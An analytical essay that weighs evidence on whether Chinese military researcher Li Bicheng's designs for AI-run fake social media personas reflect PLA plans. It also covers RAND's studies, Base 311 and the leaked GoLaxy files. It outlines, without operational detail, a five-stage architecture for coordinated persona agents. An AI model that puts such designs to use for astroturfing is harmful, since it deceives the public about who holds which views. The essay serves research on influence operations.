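# Li Bicheng and the Chinese military's interest in generative AI for social media manipulation

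## Li Bicheng's military ties and the RAND studies

Li Bicheng is a Chinese researcher who studies how to steer public opinion online. Until 2016 he worked at research institutions of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, and he is now a professor at Huaqiao University, a civilian university. Since at least 2016 he has published designs for software that would run large numbers of fake social media accounts. Each account would have an invented identity, or persona, with its own age, job and way of talking, and together the accounts would make a position look widely held. In English this tactic is called astroturfing, which means faking grassroots support while hiding who is behind it. Li's own term is "online public opinion guidance", which in Chinese usage covers managing opinion at home as well as influencing it abroad.

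Much of what English-language readers can learn about Li comes from RAND, an American nonprofit that does a good deal of defence research. In *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023) made him their main illustration of how the Chinese military might use generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video. They were struck by his foresight. In 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Li complained that existing fake accounts all sounded alike and described a network of AI-run personas realistic enough to simulate public agreement on matters the Chinese Communist Party cares about. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that has learned from huge amounts of text to write and converse, is an obvious remedy for that sameness. Marcellino and colleagues also noted that one of Li's 2019 co-authors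 came from Base 311, the PLA's only known operational unit for influence operations, which are organised and often covert efforts to change what an audience believes or does.

The strength of Li's work as evidence of the Chinese military's interest depends largely on whom he works for. His designs are something like plans if he serves in the organisation that runs social media manipulation, but if he is a professor with a military past, they are proposals that the PLA may or may not have noticed.

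### The military background

The PLA belongs to the Communist Party, not to the Chinese state, and its first duty is to keep the Party in power, so public opinion is a military concern at home as much as abroad. *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024) traces the Party's alarm about social media to the Arab Spring, the uprisings of the early 2010s in which protesters organised online against authoritarian governments.

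In the mid-2000s the PLA developed the "Three Warfares" concept for its influence work: psychological, public opinion and legal warfare. Social media work generally came under public opinion warfare. Since the late 2010s PLA writers have increasingly preferred the term "cognitive domain operations" for the combined use of psychological and cyber means to shape how an adversary thinks and decides. Beauchamp-Mustafaga sees it as an update of the Three Warfares for AI and considers it the leading concept for the PLA's online influence work.

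The cognitive domain is a popular concept, but its official standing is less certain. The PLA's dictionary of military terms, which dates from 2011, does not define it. In 2020, the PLA's National Defense University listed space, networks, the deep sea, the polar regions, biology and intelligence as new domains of warfare, but not cognition. A PLA researcher who writes confidently about winning the cognitive domain may therefore be describing policy or lobbying for it.

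Base 311, also designated Unit 61716, predates the newer vocabulary. In the Jamestown Foundation's *Exploring Chinese Military Thinking on Social Media Manipulation Against Taiwan* (2021), Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Jessica Drun identified it as the main Chinese military unit aiming psychological warfare at Taiwan, and cited a 2013 study that already treated it as an operational command for political warfare. It then belonged to the General Political Department, the PLA's old organ for political work. Xi Jinping's reorganisation of the armed forces abolished that department and, at the end of 2015, created the Strategic Support Force (SSF), a branch for space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare. Base 311 moved into the SSF, where Marcellino and colleagues place it under the Network Systems Department. The move put propaganda and hacking specialists in the same branch.

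The PLA dissolved the SSF in April 2024, a little over eight years after creating it. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the SSF's information warfare section became a new PLA Cyberspace Force. Base 311 may well have become part of that force, but this is an inference from its place in the SSF, as the newspaper's account does not mention the base.

### What RAND published, and from what sources

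Marcellino and colleagues drafted their paper in February 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, updated it lightly in May and published it in September. They discuss Li in about two pages, relying mainly on four of his papers, from 2016, 2019, 2020 and January 2023. Two short endnotes cover his funding and affiliation. In October, two of the five authors, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino (2023), put the case more strongly in a *TIME* commentary, *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation*. They called Li "the ultimate insider" and treated his articles as a sign that a flood of AI-assisted Chinese influence operations was coming.

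On 1 February 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and used Li to illustrate the PLA's likely readiness to adopt generative AI. The testimony drew on publicly available Chinese-language sources, mainly military newspapers and journals.

The full-length study, *Dr. Li Bicheng or How China Learned to Stop Worrying and Love*, by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, followed on 1 October 2024 and covers Li and his setting in 183 pages. Yang (2024), in the Epoch Times article *Chinese Military Aims to Use AI to Boost Disinformation Campaigns*, reports that it draws on more than 220 articles by Li in Chinese academic journals and over 20 in English from international conferences. The earlier paper drew on four papers and used only the passages relevant to generative AI. The larger source base allowed the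 researchers to follow Li's interests over many years. They also added a technical evaluation of his designs and a chapter comparing him with other Chinese writers on the subject.

All this work concerns what Beauchamp-Mustafaga calls the inputs to Chinese social media manipulation, meaning the doctrine, research and planning that come before a campaign. In studies of outputs, an analyst starts with fake accounts that a platform or a government has caught, tries to work out who ran them, and infers what the operators wanted and were able to do. These studies miss campaigns that nobody catches, and tying a caught one to a particular Chinese agency is very difficult. Beauchamp-Mustafaga described the result to the commission as "inherently an incomplete and retrospective reverse engineering" of Chinese intent and capability.

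Inputs such as published research are also hard to interpret. Researchers publish proposals that nobody adopts, and secret work doesn't appear in journals. The number of articles can mislead too. Beauchamp-Mustafaga noticed that two lead authors had each republished material from a 2023 article about ChatGPT elsewhere within about three months, so counting articles would overstate how many people in and around the PLA were thinking about the subject.

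Published papers also do not show how good the PLA is at running campaigns. Beauchamp-Mustafaga assumes that it performs relatively well, partly because investigators so seldom attribute campaigns to it. That may be right, but investigators would also attribute few campaigns to the PLA if it ran very few.

Marcellino and colleagues introduced Li's 2019 design as a match for the threat they had just outlined, so it illustrates that threat well but isn't a representative example. The 2024 study partly addresses this with a chapter on other writers. It also cautions, in a passage Yang quotes, that the Chinese military is probably only one of many bodies doing this work for the Party and the state.

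### The records of Li's ties

Li's military past is the best-established part of the record. Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission that Li had spent his entire career at PLA research institutions before his present post. In their 2023 paper, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino wrote that he had a long research career at the PLA's "top information warfare research institute". Neither the testimony nor the paper names the institutions, so they don't show which part of the PLA he served.

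The SSF was created at the very end of 2015, and Li changed jobs in 2016. Even if his institute joined the new branch immediately, he could have belonged to it for some months at most. RAND's paper and testimony contain no evidence that the institute did so.

Smith and colleagues give the 2016 move about five pages, more than they give to Li's earlier career or his funding. The move appears to have made him a civilian, since he lists Huaqiao University as his affiliation and no longer claims one with the PLA. However, Chinese military authors sometimes publish under civilian-looking affiliations. Two Base 311 researchers signed a 2018 article as staff of the Huayi Broadcasting Corporation, which Marcellino and colleagues describe as a well-known front for the base, though they make no such claim about Huaqiao. Many military researchers move to universities and keep their subject and their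 old colleagues, so a publication list would look much the same whether the move was genuine or a cover.

The 2019 paper is Li's most specific link to an operational unit. He wrote it with Hu Huaping and Xiong Yao for *National Defense Technology*, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino rank among the Chinese military's top academic journals. RAND's 2023 paper and the testimony both state that one co-author was at Base 311, but not which one. Hu seems the likelier of the two, though the evidence is inconclusive. The Washington Times reports that Hu studied the impact of social media on Donald Trump's impeachment. It also quotes the judgement in RAND's 2024 report that Hu was working on content tailored to American political debate, which would fit a unit of that kind. Xiong co-wrote another paper with Li in 2020, about simulating the same sort of system, as a student or university colleague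 might.

One shared paper shows that Li and a member of the base worked together on a problem that interested them both, but not that the base commissioned the design or ever used it. Marcellino and colleagues see the collaboration as a sign of Li's "special importance within the PLA", noting that it came right after Taiwan had accused the base of interfering in an election. But two pages later they describe the same accusation as one against the SSF, the base's parent branch, which weakens their point because the accusation may not have concerned the base itself. The Washington Times also reports that in 2019 and 2020 Li quoted a Chinese intelligence official, Wang Danna, on online public opinion warfare in U.S. presidential elections. That is a much weaker link than a shared paper, since it shows only that Li had read Wang's work.

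Marcellino and colleagues list two grants (14BXW028 and 19BXW110) from the National Social Science Fund, which is civilian. The grants show that the Chinese state considered Li's subject worth funding, but they are not evidence of military sponsorship. If the leading digits give the year of the award, as they normally do in the fund's numbering, the earlier grant dates from 2014, when Li still worked for the PLA. He would then have had civilian funding while employed by the military.

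The claim of military funding comes from Beauchamp-Mustafaga, who testified that Li "continues to receive PLA funding for his research" and continues to write with PLA researchers. The testimony gives no programme, grant number or sum. If the claim is right, the funding is better evidence of a current tie than any co-authored paper, because somebody in the PLA must have decided to pay for the work. But armed forces in many countries fund research by university professors they do not employ.

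Marcellino and colleagues at RAND infer from Li's joint research with PLA organisations that he "likely still maintains his PLA ties". Their labels for him are less careful. The 2023 paper calls him a "Chinese military researcher", and the subtitle of the 2024 report calls him a "PLA researcher". The label used in the testimony, "PLA-affiliated researcher", fits the records best.

RAND's *China, AI, and Social Media Manipulation* (2024), the newsletter that announced the long report, said only that Li "may be" the Chinese military's leading expert on generative AI. Press coverage dropped this qualification within days. The Washington Times said he was leading the Chinese military into adopting AI, and Yang wrote that he is believed to be at least partly responsible for managing influence campaigns. The 2023 paper and the testimony present him as a designer and a theorist, and offer no evidence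 that he manages anything. "SSF researcher" is also an overstatement. It would be accurate only if he had held a post in that branch, either in his last months with the PLA or alongside his university chair, and neither the paper nor the testimony documents one.

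## The automated campaign system in Li's papers

Li described his system in four articles. The first, from October 2016, is a general plan, and the second, from June 2019, is a design. The third, from October 2020, covers simulating and building such a system. The fourth, from January 2023, studies one small part of the language technology it would need.

### The plan of 2016

Li was the sole author of the 2016 article, "Model for a System of Online Public Opinion Struggle and Countermeasures". In it, he called on the PLA to get better at "online information deception" and "online public opinion guidance", which Marcellino and colleagues describe as the cornerstones of social media manipulation.

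The PLA's interest in fake content was already more than a decade old. Marcellino and colleagues place the article in a series of military writings, going back to at least 2005, on "synthetic information", meaning fabricated material that includes some genuine material. Other authors in the series had imagined videos in which a fake enemy leader gives false orders to troops. Li was more interested in the whole process of a campaign, which Yang describes in six steps: find the key information, choose the media to carry it, write content to suit each platform, decide when and how to release it, have several sources spread it until it becomes a hot topic, and keep shaping the surroundings to widen its influence.

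Most of that list is also ordinary marketing work. According to Yang, Li looked for ways to have AI do the work in place of the "50 Cent Army", the pro-government commenters whose nickname comes from the belief that they earned half a yuan per post.

Civilian researchers were automating opinion guidance too. Three months before Li's article appeared, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2016) presented a working system in *一种在线社交网络的自适应观点引导模型及实现* (roughly, "An adaptive opinion-guidance model for online social networks and its implementation"). Their software estimated how users felt about an event and picked out those with negative views. It then recommended posts or accounts that were close to those users' interests but more positive, and adjusted the recommendations as their views changed. They reported that it could steer users' opinions in experiments. One author worked for the company that runs Weibo,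 the Chinese counterpart of Twitter. A platform can do this without fake accounts because it controls what its users see, while an outsider has to post through accounts that other users believe in.

### The complaint behind the 2019 design

The 2019 article "Intelligent Agent Model for Online Public Opinion Guidance" addresses that problem. Li and his two co-authors attributed the sameness of fake accounts to automated posting, which was "mechanized without regard for personality, occupation, and age differences". This made the posts easy to identify and delete.

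RAND's researchers disagree slightly about whose posts Li meant. In the 2023 paper, Marcellino and colleagues think he was describing traditional social bots (accounts run wholly or partly by software) and human trolls in general. In his testimony, Beauchamp-Mustafaga reads the same sentence as describing the PLA's own shortcomings. RAND's translation of the sentence fits both readings. If Beauchamp-Mustafaga is right, the PLA was already running automated accounts by 2019. On the other reading, anyone who had followed the research on bots could have made the complaint.

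### One order through the five stages

The "intelligent agent" in the title is a program that runs a persona. In computer science, an agent is any software that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to pursue a goal, and the term is much older than LLMs. Li's model has five capabilities, and following a single order shows how they fit together. Suppose a command centre wants a government policy to look more popular than it is.

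The agent first receives an order and a description of current public opinion. The order gives a goal chosen by people and sets the topic, style and emotional tone of the posts. In the second stage, the system uses these instructions to draft the posts, choosing a suitable text-generation model from those available and giving the posts particular character traits. One persona might welcome a policy warmly while another grumbles that it was overdue.

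In the third stage, the agent decides when and how to use the drafts, adapting its timing and method to what people are currently saying online. The fourth stage combines the drafts and the plan with the behaviour set for the persona, and publishes the posts on various websites. The fifth coordinates several agents, because creating the appearance of a consensus takes many personas that support one another without looking as if they share an operator.

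The stages do not run strictly in sequence. Coordination has to happen while the agents time and publish their posts, and delivery and coordination share a box in the diagram that Marcellino and colleagues adapted from Li's 2020 article. The published posts also become part of the online debate that the third stage monitors, which creates a feedback loop.

None of the five capabilities has a person check posts before they are published. People set the objective, train the models and can presumably change course by sending a new order. Smith and colleagues treat a human role as something Li designed into the system, so he was not trying to remove people from it. There would also be a political reason to keep a reviewer, because software that writes its own posts may stray from the Party's domestic propaganda lines. Marcellino and colleagues note that even covert Chinese campaigns tend to stick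 to those lines.

### Simulation in 2020, emotional text in 2023

Li wrote the October 2020 article, "Simulation Deduction Model and System Construction for Intelligent Online Public Opinion Guidance", with Xiong Yao, Huang Tao and Pan Le. "Simulation deduction" refers to working through a campaign in a computer model. In the diagram, training produces the models that write the posts, and the command centre's orders set the theme, tone and style. A separate branch selects the timing and method.

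Simulation lets a designer test a campaign without exposing any accounts, but the results are only as accurate as the simulated public. Simulating public opinion is also a respectable academic subject. In *Response Generation in Social Network with Topic and Emotion Constraints*, Cao, Cao and colleagues (2024) worked on generating replies with a chosen topic and emotion for a platform that simulates how public opinion develops. Li's second stage needs much the same ability, so readers can infer little about a researcher's intentions from such work unless the researcher states them, as Li does.

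Smith and colleagues cover the testing in Li's programme in their 2024 report. But RAND based its case in the 2023 paper and the testimony on the design alone, and neither document gives a figure for how well any part of the system performed. According to Yang's summary of the 2024 report, the RAND researchers describe Li's recent work as a broad effort to combine technologies that could automate the steps of a campaign, which would make him more an integrator than an inventor. In the chapter evaluating his designs, Smith and colleagues also judge that Li and the wider Chinese party-state will be able to use generative AI.

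The January 2023 article, "Affective Text Generation with Hard Constraints", is much narrower. Li and his co-author, Gong Zhenkai, wanted a language model to convey emotion better. A "hard constraint" in this field is a requirement that the output must meet. *Latent Variables Improve Hard-Constrained Controllable Text Generation on Weak Correlation* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), for example, requires the text to contain specified words. Li and Gong used a version of BERT that had been fine-tuned, or given extra training, for their task. BERT, which Google introduced in 2018, learned language by filling in words missing from sentences, and it is better suited to analysing text than to writing it at length.

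The article came out about two months after the public release of ChatGPT, which could write emotional text on request. Academic publishing is slow, so Li and Gong had very probably finished their work before ChatGPT was available. Still, the article shows the state of Li's own technology more than three years after the 2019 design. Yang reports that in 2023 Li still considered automated posting inefficient.

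### Three generations of manipulation

Marcellino and colleagues place the 2023 article in the second of three generations of social media manipulation. First-generation bots were simple programs that posted mostly human-written text. They were easy to catch because they posted continuously and could not hold a conversation. Second-generation bots could fill out their profiles with material from the internet, post at more natural times and interact with people to a limited extent. This generation also includes early deepfakes, such as the 2022 video of a fake President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian forces to surrender. The third generation uses generative AI to produce tailored text and images in large quantities, and its software can also manage distribution.

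Li and Gong's article falls into the second generation because of its BERT model. That is a reasonable judgement about quality, but the boundary is not sharp, since BERT and the GPT models behind ChatGPT are both transformers, the same broad type of neural network. Marcellino and colleagues concede in a note that deepfakes are also technically generative AI, but argue that the newer models are substantially different. The generations are best treated as a rough scale of what an operator can do. On that scale, Li's 2019 design belongs to the third generation, although the tools he is known to have worked with belong to the second.

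Scale is also central to RAND's main argument about generative AI, which is that it improves the messenger more than the message. Propagandists could always write a good lie, but they struggled to surround it with thousands of believable people. Marcellino and colleagues write that more convincing accounts required more human labour, and that investigators often caught networks because the accounts repeated the same content. A language model removes much of that labour. It can give a persona a football team, a spouse and a regional way of talking, and have it mention politics only now and then. Li's complaint about age, job and personality was also about the messenger.

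The argument is persuasive about text, but a messenger also needs an account, a history and a place in a network of other users. Marcellino and colleagues write early on that obtaining fake accounts has never been a great hurdle, but later suggest that accounts may become the new limiting factor and that platforms should concentrate on them. The second view seems better for a world in which anyone can generate convincing text.

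Some evidence suggests that accounts can write plausible posts without forming a realistic network. In *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng, Carley and colleagues (2026) used LLMs, network analysis and manual work to create personas, their posts and their interactions. The resulting accounts differed from real bots and real people in both their language and their pattern of connections. This was a simulation, and an operator with more money or a newer model might do better. But the simulation tested whole networks, which Li's design depends on more than any single post.

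### What language models could fill in

LLMs fit the second of Li's five stages, writing in character, almost perfectly. Marcellino and colleagues were more tentative in 2023 about adapting, publishing and coordinating, writing only that LLMs "may" help. They pointed to early experiments in which models planned a task, attempted it and revised their approach. They did not list the first stage, receiving orders and a picture of public opinion, among those that generative AI would improve.

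One obstacle at the time was memory. ChatGPT could draw on only about 3,000 words of a conversation, enough for a short exchange but not for keeping a persona's life story consistent over months. Marcellino and colleagues saw the limit rise as they wrote. The models they considered in February 2023 could take in two to four pages of text, and a few months later the figure was eight, with reports of 40. They also warned that attentive readers could often sense something wrong, and that longer conversations might expose bots.

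The AI agents of 2026 have removed much of this difficulty. They can work through long tasks, keep notes, use other software and divide work among themselves. *Understanding Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the methods behind them, treats the shift from language models to autonomous agents as affecting the whole field, from training algorithms to computing infrastructure. Li's third, fourth and fifth stages were research problems in 2019, but as software they now look like an ordinary use of agents.

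The hardest remaining problem is telling whether the campaign is working. Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results. It works best where a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests, but no such test exists for public opinion. An agent can count likes and replies, but these come only from accounts that respond, some of which may be bots. The third stage can therefore adapt quickly to what is visible online and still misjudge what the public thinks. The first stage has the same weakness, even though an LLM can now summarise a vast number of posts for the command centre. Agents also do not solve the problem of accounts, because the platforms still decide which ones stay up.

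### Did Li foresee generative AI?

Marcellino and colleagues at RAND wrote that Li accurately predicted the AI capability that online public opinion warfare would need. Beauchamp-Mustafaga, also of RAND, went further, telling the commission that Li "essentially foresaw the rise of generative AI".

Li saw that automated accounts failed because they had no character, and he specified software that would give them one and connect it to planning and delivery. The papers, as RAND describes them, do not show that he expected generative AI itself. They describe what the software should do but do not include a working system.

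The timing is also less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early LLM, in February 2019, although Marcellino and colleagues write that LLMs were not available when Li did his research that year. OpenAI initially withheld the full model, partly out of concern that people would use it to produce fake content for social media, so the idea that language models could power fake accounts was already public. Li may have finished his article before the announcement, and GPT-2 could not have run his system, since it worked mainly in English and its text soon became incoherent. Even so, by the time his article appeared in June, a reader of the technical news could see how text generation was likely to develop.

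Li's design suggests an older way of thinking about text generation. In the second stage, the system chooses among text-generation models to suit the topic, style and tone, whereas a single modern LLM can write as almost any character. If Li had expected such general-purpose models, he would have had little reason to include this step.

Some of Li's apparent foresight comes from how others have retold his work. In their *TIME* commentary, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Marcellino illustrate his 2019 idea with the Party's handling of COVID-19, which was unknown when his article came out. Marcellino and colleagues captioned his 2020 diagram as a vision for "Generative AI–Driven Social Media Manipulation". When Beauchamp-Mustafaga reproduced it for the commission five months later, the caption read only "AI-Driven", which is closer to what Li drew.

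## Whether the Chinese military has adopted such systems

Beauchamp-Mustafaga told the commission in February 2024 that there was "no direct evidence" that the PLA had adopted generative AI for its online influence operations. He argued that it could do so whenever it chose, and cited Li as an example of its readiness. By the end of his testimony, he treated adoption as certain and asked only how quickly and how well the PLA would do it.

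His case that the PLA had the ability was strong even then. The military could use open models such as Falcon or a leaked copy of Meta's LLaMA, and Chinese companies had an estimated 130 LLMs in development by September 2023. Even the original ChatGPT would have been good enough for the job. The main evidence against his case came from researchers at the China Electronics Technology Group, which supplies command systems to the PLA. In April 2023 they reported that Chinese companies were two to three years behind ChatGPT and that the military industry was far behind those companies. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have since released capable models that anyone can download, so the PLA's ability is hardly in question any more.

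Adopting such a system requires a commander who wants it, a budget and people to run it, and a published article is not evidence of any of these. In 2023, Marcellino and colleagues wrote that Li "has likely helped the PLA operationalize AI" for information warfare, but they did not name any unit that had received a working system.

### What PLA authors asked for

Articles from Base 311 are better evidence than Li's because the people who wrote them worked in the unit that would use the tools. In an October 2018 article on equipment for cognitive domain operations, Liu Huiyan and three colleagues at the base urged the PLA to speed up research on synthetic speech, on technology for releasing propaganda on social platforms in real time, and on using big data to track internet users' mood.

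Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the article probably reflected preparations to interfere in Taiwan's elections the following month. Its mention of platforms popular in Taiwan fits this reading, as does the Taiwanese government's accusation against the SSF, though the government published no specific evidence. But a unit calling for faster research in October could not expect results by November, and if it already had the tools, it would have had less reason to call for the research. The article shows fairly clearly that people at Base 311 wanted more automation in 2018 and suggests that they did not yet have much.

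In the same year two other authors from the base, Weng and Chen, wrote what Marcellino and colleagues take to be a how-to guide for manipulating Facebook. They recommended joining existing communities, taking part in harmless conversation and raising politics only later. This work is slow and requires people who know the language and culture well, and PLA authors routinely complain that they have too few such people. Marcellino and colleagues worry that generative AI would be especially good at this work, but nothing in their summary suggests that Weng and Chen had software in mind.

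By 2022, some PLA researchers were calling for the use of bots. Long Yameng and Zhou Yang wrote in the journal *Military Correspondent* that China "must have the courage to use social bots" and should drown out an enemy's social network with "information bombing". The appeal to courage suggests that they were lobbying for the tactic rather than describing routine PLA practice. Their tactic is also cruder than Li's, because it depends on volume more than on believable accounts, while Li's personas have to pass for people. The 2023 article by China Electronics Technology Group researchers came closer to Li's idea, describing ChatGPT-based bots with personalities and political positions that could keep up long conversations.

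Beauchamp-Mustafaga gave the commission several possible reasons for the lack of direct evidence. Open sources may miss the work, the PLA may be slow, or it may have decided that generative AI is not worth pursuing. He also noted that SSF researchers, who would probably support any such project, had published relatively little on generative AI. In an October 2023 article, they reviewed familiar concerns without proposing any development work.

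Secrecy could explain the silence, but members of Base 311 discussed their equipment needs in an open journal in 2018, so secrecy would fully explain it only if the rules had tightened since then. The SSF's dissolution two months after the testimony makes this indicator harder to follow.

### Doubts about the technology and the Party line

PLA authors have also expressed doubts. Hu Xiaofeng, a well-known PLA researcher, wrote in March 2023 that the military would inevitably use technology like ChatGPT, and listed fake news among the uses. He also warned against overestimating it, citing problems with training data, a lack of transparency and uncertainty about whether people would trust the models. A month later, Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe wrote in *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, that full military use was still "relatively far away", for much the same reasons. Another article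 in the paper warned that models invent information and struggle with puns and historical allusions.

Most of these doubts matter less for propaganda than for other military work. Officers need to know why a model recommends a target, but not why it wrote a particular social media comment. Invented facts are also hardly a problem in disinformation. Even the shortage of data may be manageable, since Marcellino and colleagues think the Chinese government could easily train a model on Taiwanese social media.

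Political risk is the exception, because it is greatest in propaganda. Even covert posts usually have to keep to the Party's domestic line. That is hard to guarantee with an LLM, which writes something new each time, so nobody can check every possible output in advance. Chinese experts have described asking ChatGPT about the origins of COVID-19 and getting the answer "China". If a PLA persona posted that, the officer in charge would have to account for it.

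According to Beauchamp-Mustafaga, PLA organisations might either avoid generative AI for fear of a backlash inside the system or spend time and effort on politically reliable models, which would very likely perform worse. Human reviewers could catch many errors, but this would require some of the labour that the software was meant to save.

The rule also makes personas less believable. A persona posing as a Taiwanese voter will not convince many Taiwanese voters if it never criticises Beijing. It might have to complain about Chinese military exercises before arguing for compromise. Marcellino and colleagues leave open whether the Party and the PLA would allow such unorthodox messages, even for use only abroad.

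### Whether the audience is Chinese or foreign

All of this assumes that Li was writing about foreign audiences, but much Chinese research on "online public opinion guidance" is civilian and concerns domestic opinion. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Censorship Practices of the People's Republic of China* (2024) lists such guidance among Xi Jinping's reforms of domestic information control.

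China also has a large market for software to monitor and influence online opinion. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a study for the German Marshall Fund, Ohlberg (2026) describes how a central directive in 2016 made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents". Universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices now routinely buy software that warns them of online criticism. Many suppliers also sell systems for assigning tasks to paid or volunteer commenters, distributing talking points and coordinating the timing of posts.

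Some domestic proposals are very close to Li's. Chen, in *China's internet police losing man-versus-machine duel on social media*, describes a Chinese police paper that suggested planting bots in every online subculture to learn its language and to attack bots that foreign governments might control. It also described an artificial opinion leader that would win the trust of human followers and spread "positive energy" in a crisis. These personas would be aimed at Chinese users, but the techniques carry over easily to foreign audiences. Exovera (2024) found that China's "international public opinion guidance" uses many of the same tactics as its domestic censorship. A technical paper on guidance may therefore reveal little about whether its author has a domestic or a foreign audience in mind.

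Smith and colleagues answer this objection in the sixth chapter of their 2024 report by pointing to Li's interest in American social media, especially its role in U.S. politics. They also present evidence that he was concerned with generating disinformation and manipulating foreign platforms. Interest in foreign platforms alone would not answer the objection. Ohlberg found that even minor Chinese cities want their suppliers to cover Western social media, because Chinese citizens and emigrants use it and criticism of local officials can start there. Li's interest in U.S. politics is stronger evidence, since a city government has no obvious need to study American elections.

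RAND's reply makes it likely that Li had foreign audiences in mind for at least part of his work, but it does not show that anyone used his system on them. In its newsletter about the report, RAND said only that Li "may also be an advocate" of using bot networks to influence foreign opinion.

Some other military researchers have shown a clear interest in foreign countries. In 2021, researchers from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the SSF trained several models on the Twitter activity of 21 prominent American politicians. They used the models to predict how 20 senators and governors felt about China, and had intelligence analysts check the results. The software classified posts rather than writing them, but the study is better evidence than Li's papers that someone in the SSF was working on American politics.

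PLA authors usually present such work as defence against the United States. Long and Zhou justified their call for bots by citing Western smears. In a July 2023 article, Zhang Guangsheng accused the U.S. government of building an "influence machine" to subvert other countries from within. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that PLA researchers widely believe the United States is developing generative AI for use against the Party or has already deployed it. The fear has some basis, because the Pentagon opened a review of its own clandestine psychological operations in 2022. It may well be sincere, but the PLA could use the same accounts to answer an American campaign or to start its own.

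### The GoLaxy documents

The most direct claim that a PLA unit has used such a system comes from GoLaxy, a Beijing company whose Chinese name is Zhongke Tianji. Ohlberg traces the company to a laboratory at the Institute of Computing Technology, part of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. GoLaxy's chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. By 2009 the company was selling software for monitoring public opinion, and it used the 2008 Sanlu milk powder scandal as an example in its advertising. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) gives a valuation of $44.2 million as of August 2022.

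In April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to what appeared to be 399 pages of the company's internal files. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, Goldstein first took them for spam, and Brett Benson, a Mandarin-speaking political scientist at Vanderbilt, was initially "very skeptical". The New York Times reported on the files in August 2025, and Goldstein and Benson made them public in *The GoLaxy Documents*.

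GoLaxy's files include two scripts for presenting a system called GoPro to leaders of the Academy of Sciences. Neither is dated, but the speakers treat Hong Kong's national security law and a planned visit to Taiwan by Mike Pompeo, then U.S. secretary of state, as recent news, which suggests the scripts were written in 2020. GoPro was meant to detect political events, identify the people and media behind them, help staff write responses, and distribute those responses through accounts on foreign platforms. Its writing tools could continue a text or rewrite a draft in several ways without changing its meaning. The presenters also suggested using Elon Musk's remarks about China's handling of COVID-19 against Western critics.

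The figures in the scripts suggest that GoPro was much better at monitoring social media than at posting on it. The presenters claimed to collect data from 8 million sources and to monitor 9.66 million Twitter users, along with 180,000 users in Hong Kong. From these they had identified more than 3,000 main participants in the two controversies and over 100 opinion leaders. They had only "several hundred" bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms. Elsewhere in the files, the Vanderbilt researchers found profiles of at least 117 sitting U.S. lawmakers and more than 2,000 other American public figures, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025).

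In one script, the presenter said that front-line SSF units, the Ministry of State Security, the intelligence bureau of the military's Joint Staff and the State Council's Hong Kong and Macao office were already using parts of GoPro. In the other, the presenter admitted that the project had no state project funding, was at an early stage and still fell short of what the state needed. These statements could both be true if the customers had mainly taken monitoring tools, GoLaxy's established business. But the presenters were asking for support, which gave them an obvious reason to describe a trial as a deployment. A 2020 sales plan in the same files gives the security department a target of 42 million yuan and shows that three of its five sales posts were still vacant.

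Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) describes personas that GoLaxy created with tools including DeepSeek's reasoning model, which came out in January 2025. The claim about SSF units is about five years older and predates ChatGPT, so the two together do not show that the PLA was running DeepSeek personas.

GoLaxy denied the reports in a statement to The New York Times, reproduced by the AI Incident Database. It called the newspaper's information "misinformation" and said that it had built no bot network and done no work related to Hong Kong or other elections. It also began deleting references to its government work from its website. The files are still very probably genuine, though they are sales material and may exaggerate. Current and former U.S. officials backed the Times's account, and Ohlberg notes that GoLaxy had publicly listed security and military bodies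 among its clients.

Based on the files, Goldstein and Benson wrote in an essay carried by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy was "already undertaking such operations". Ohlberg later reported, however, that the fake accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. GoLaxy had trouble creating personas on Facebook and was short of money, and fully autonomous systems across the industry still seemed to be mostly in testing. She adds that little is known about what military and intelligence units buy, because they seldom publish detailed procurement records.

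Neither the GoPro scripts nor the accounts by Ohlberg, Defense One and The Record mention Li. GoPro overlaps with much of his five-capability model, but any team automating a campaign would need to monitor opinion, write posts and coordinate accounts. If anything, the files make Li look less central, because they show more than 50 people at a well-connected laboratory building a similar system within about a year of his 2019 article. The PLA could have acquired such a system without using his work.

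### PLA views of AI in 2025 and 2026

Some press coverage has treated adoption as established. After RAND published its long report in October 2024, The Washington Times wrote that the PLA was conducting three types of operations against the United States and that AI tools had greatly increased their impact. RAND was more careful in its newsletter about the report, describing China's results as limited so far and saying that generative AI "could" improve them dramatically.

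*Artificial Eyes*, a June 2025 study of generative AI in Chinese military intelligence by the security company Recorded Future, drew on patent applications, procurement records and contractors' publications as well as journal articles. According to TechNadu's summary, *PLA's Generative AI Expansion in Chinese Military Intelligence Raises Global Concerns*, the PLA is adapting models for specialised tasks such as processing satellite and signals data, but its researchers still worry about "algorithmic black boxes" and the quality of training text. They also fear that foreign agencies will use AI to feed them misleading intelligence.

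Procurement records are better evidence of intent than articles, because they show an organisation trying to buy something. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It concentrates on command, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, so it does not test whether the PLA was also trying to buy fake social media personas.

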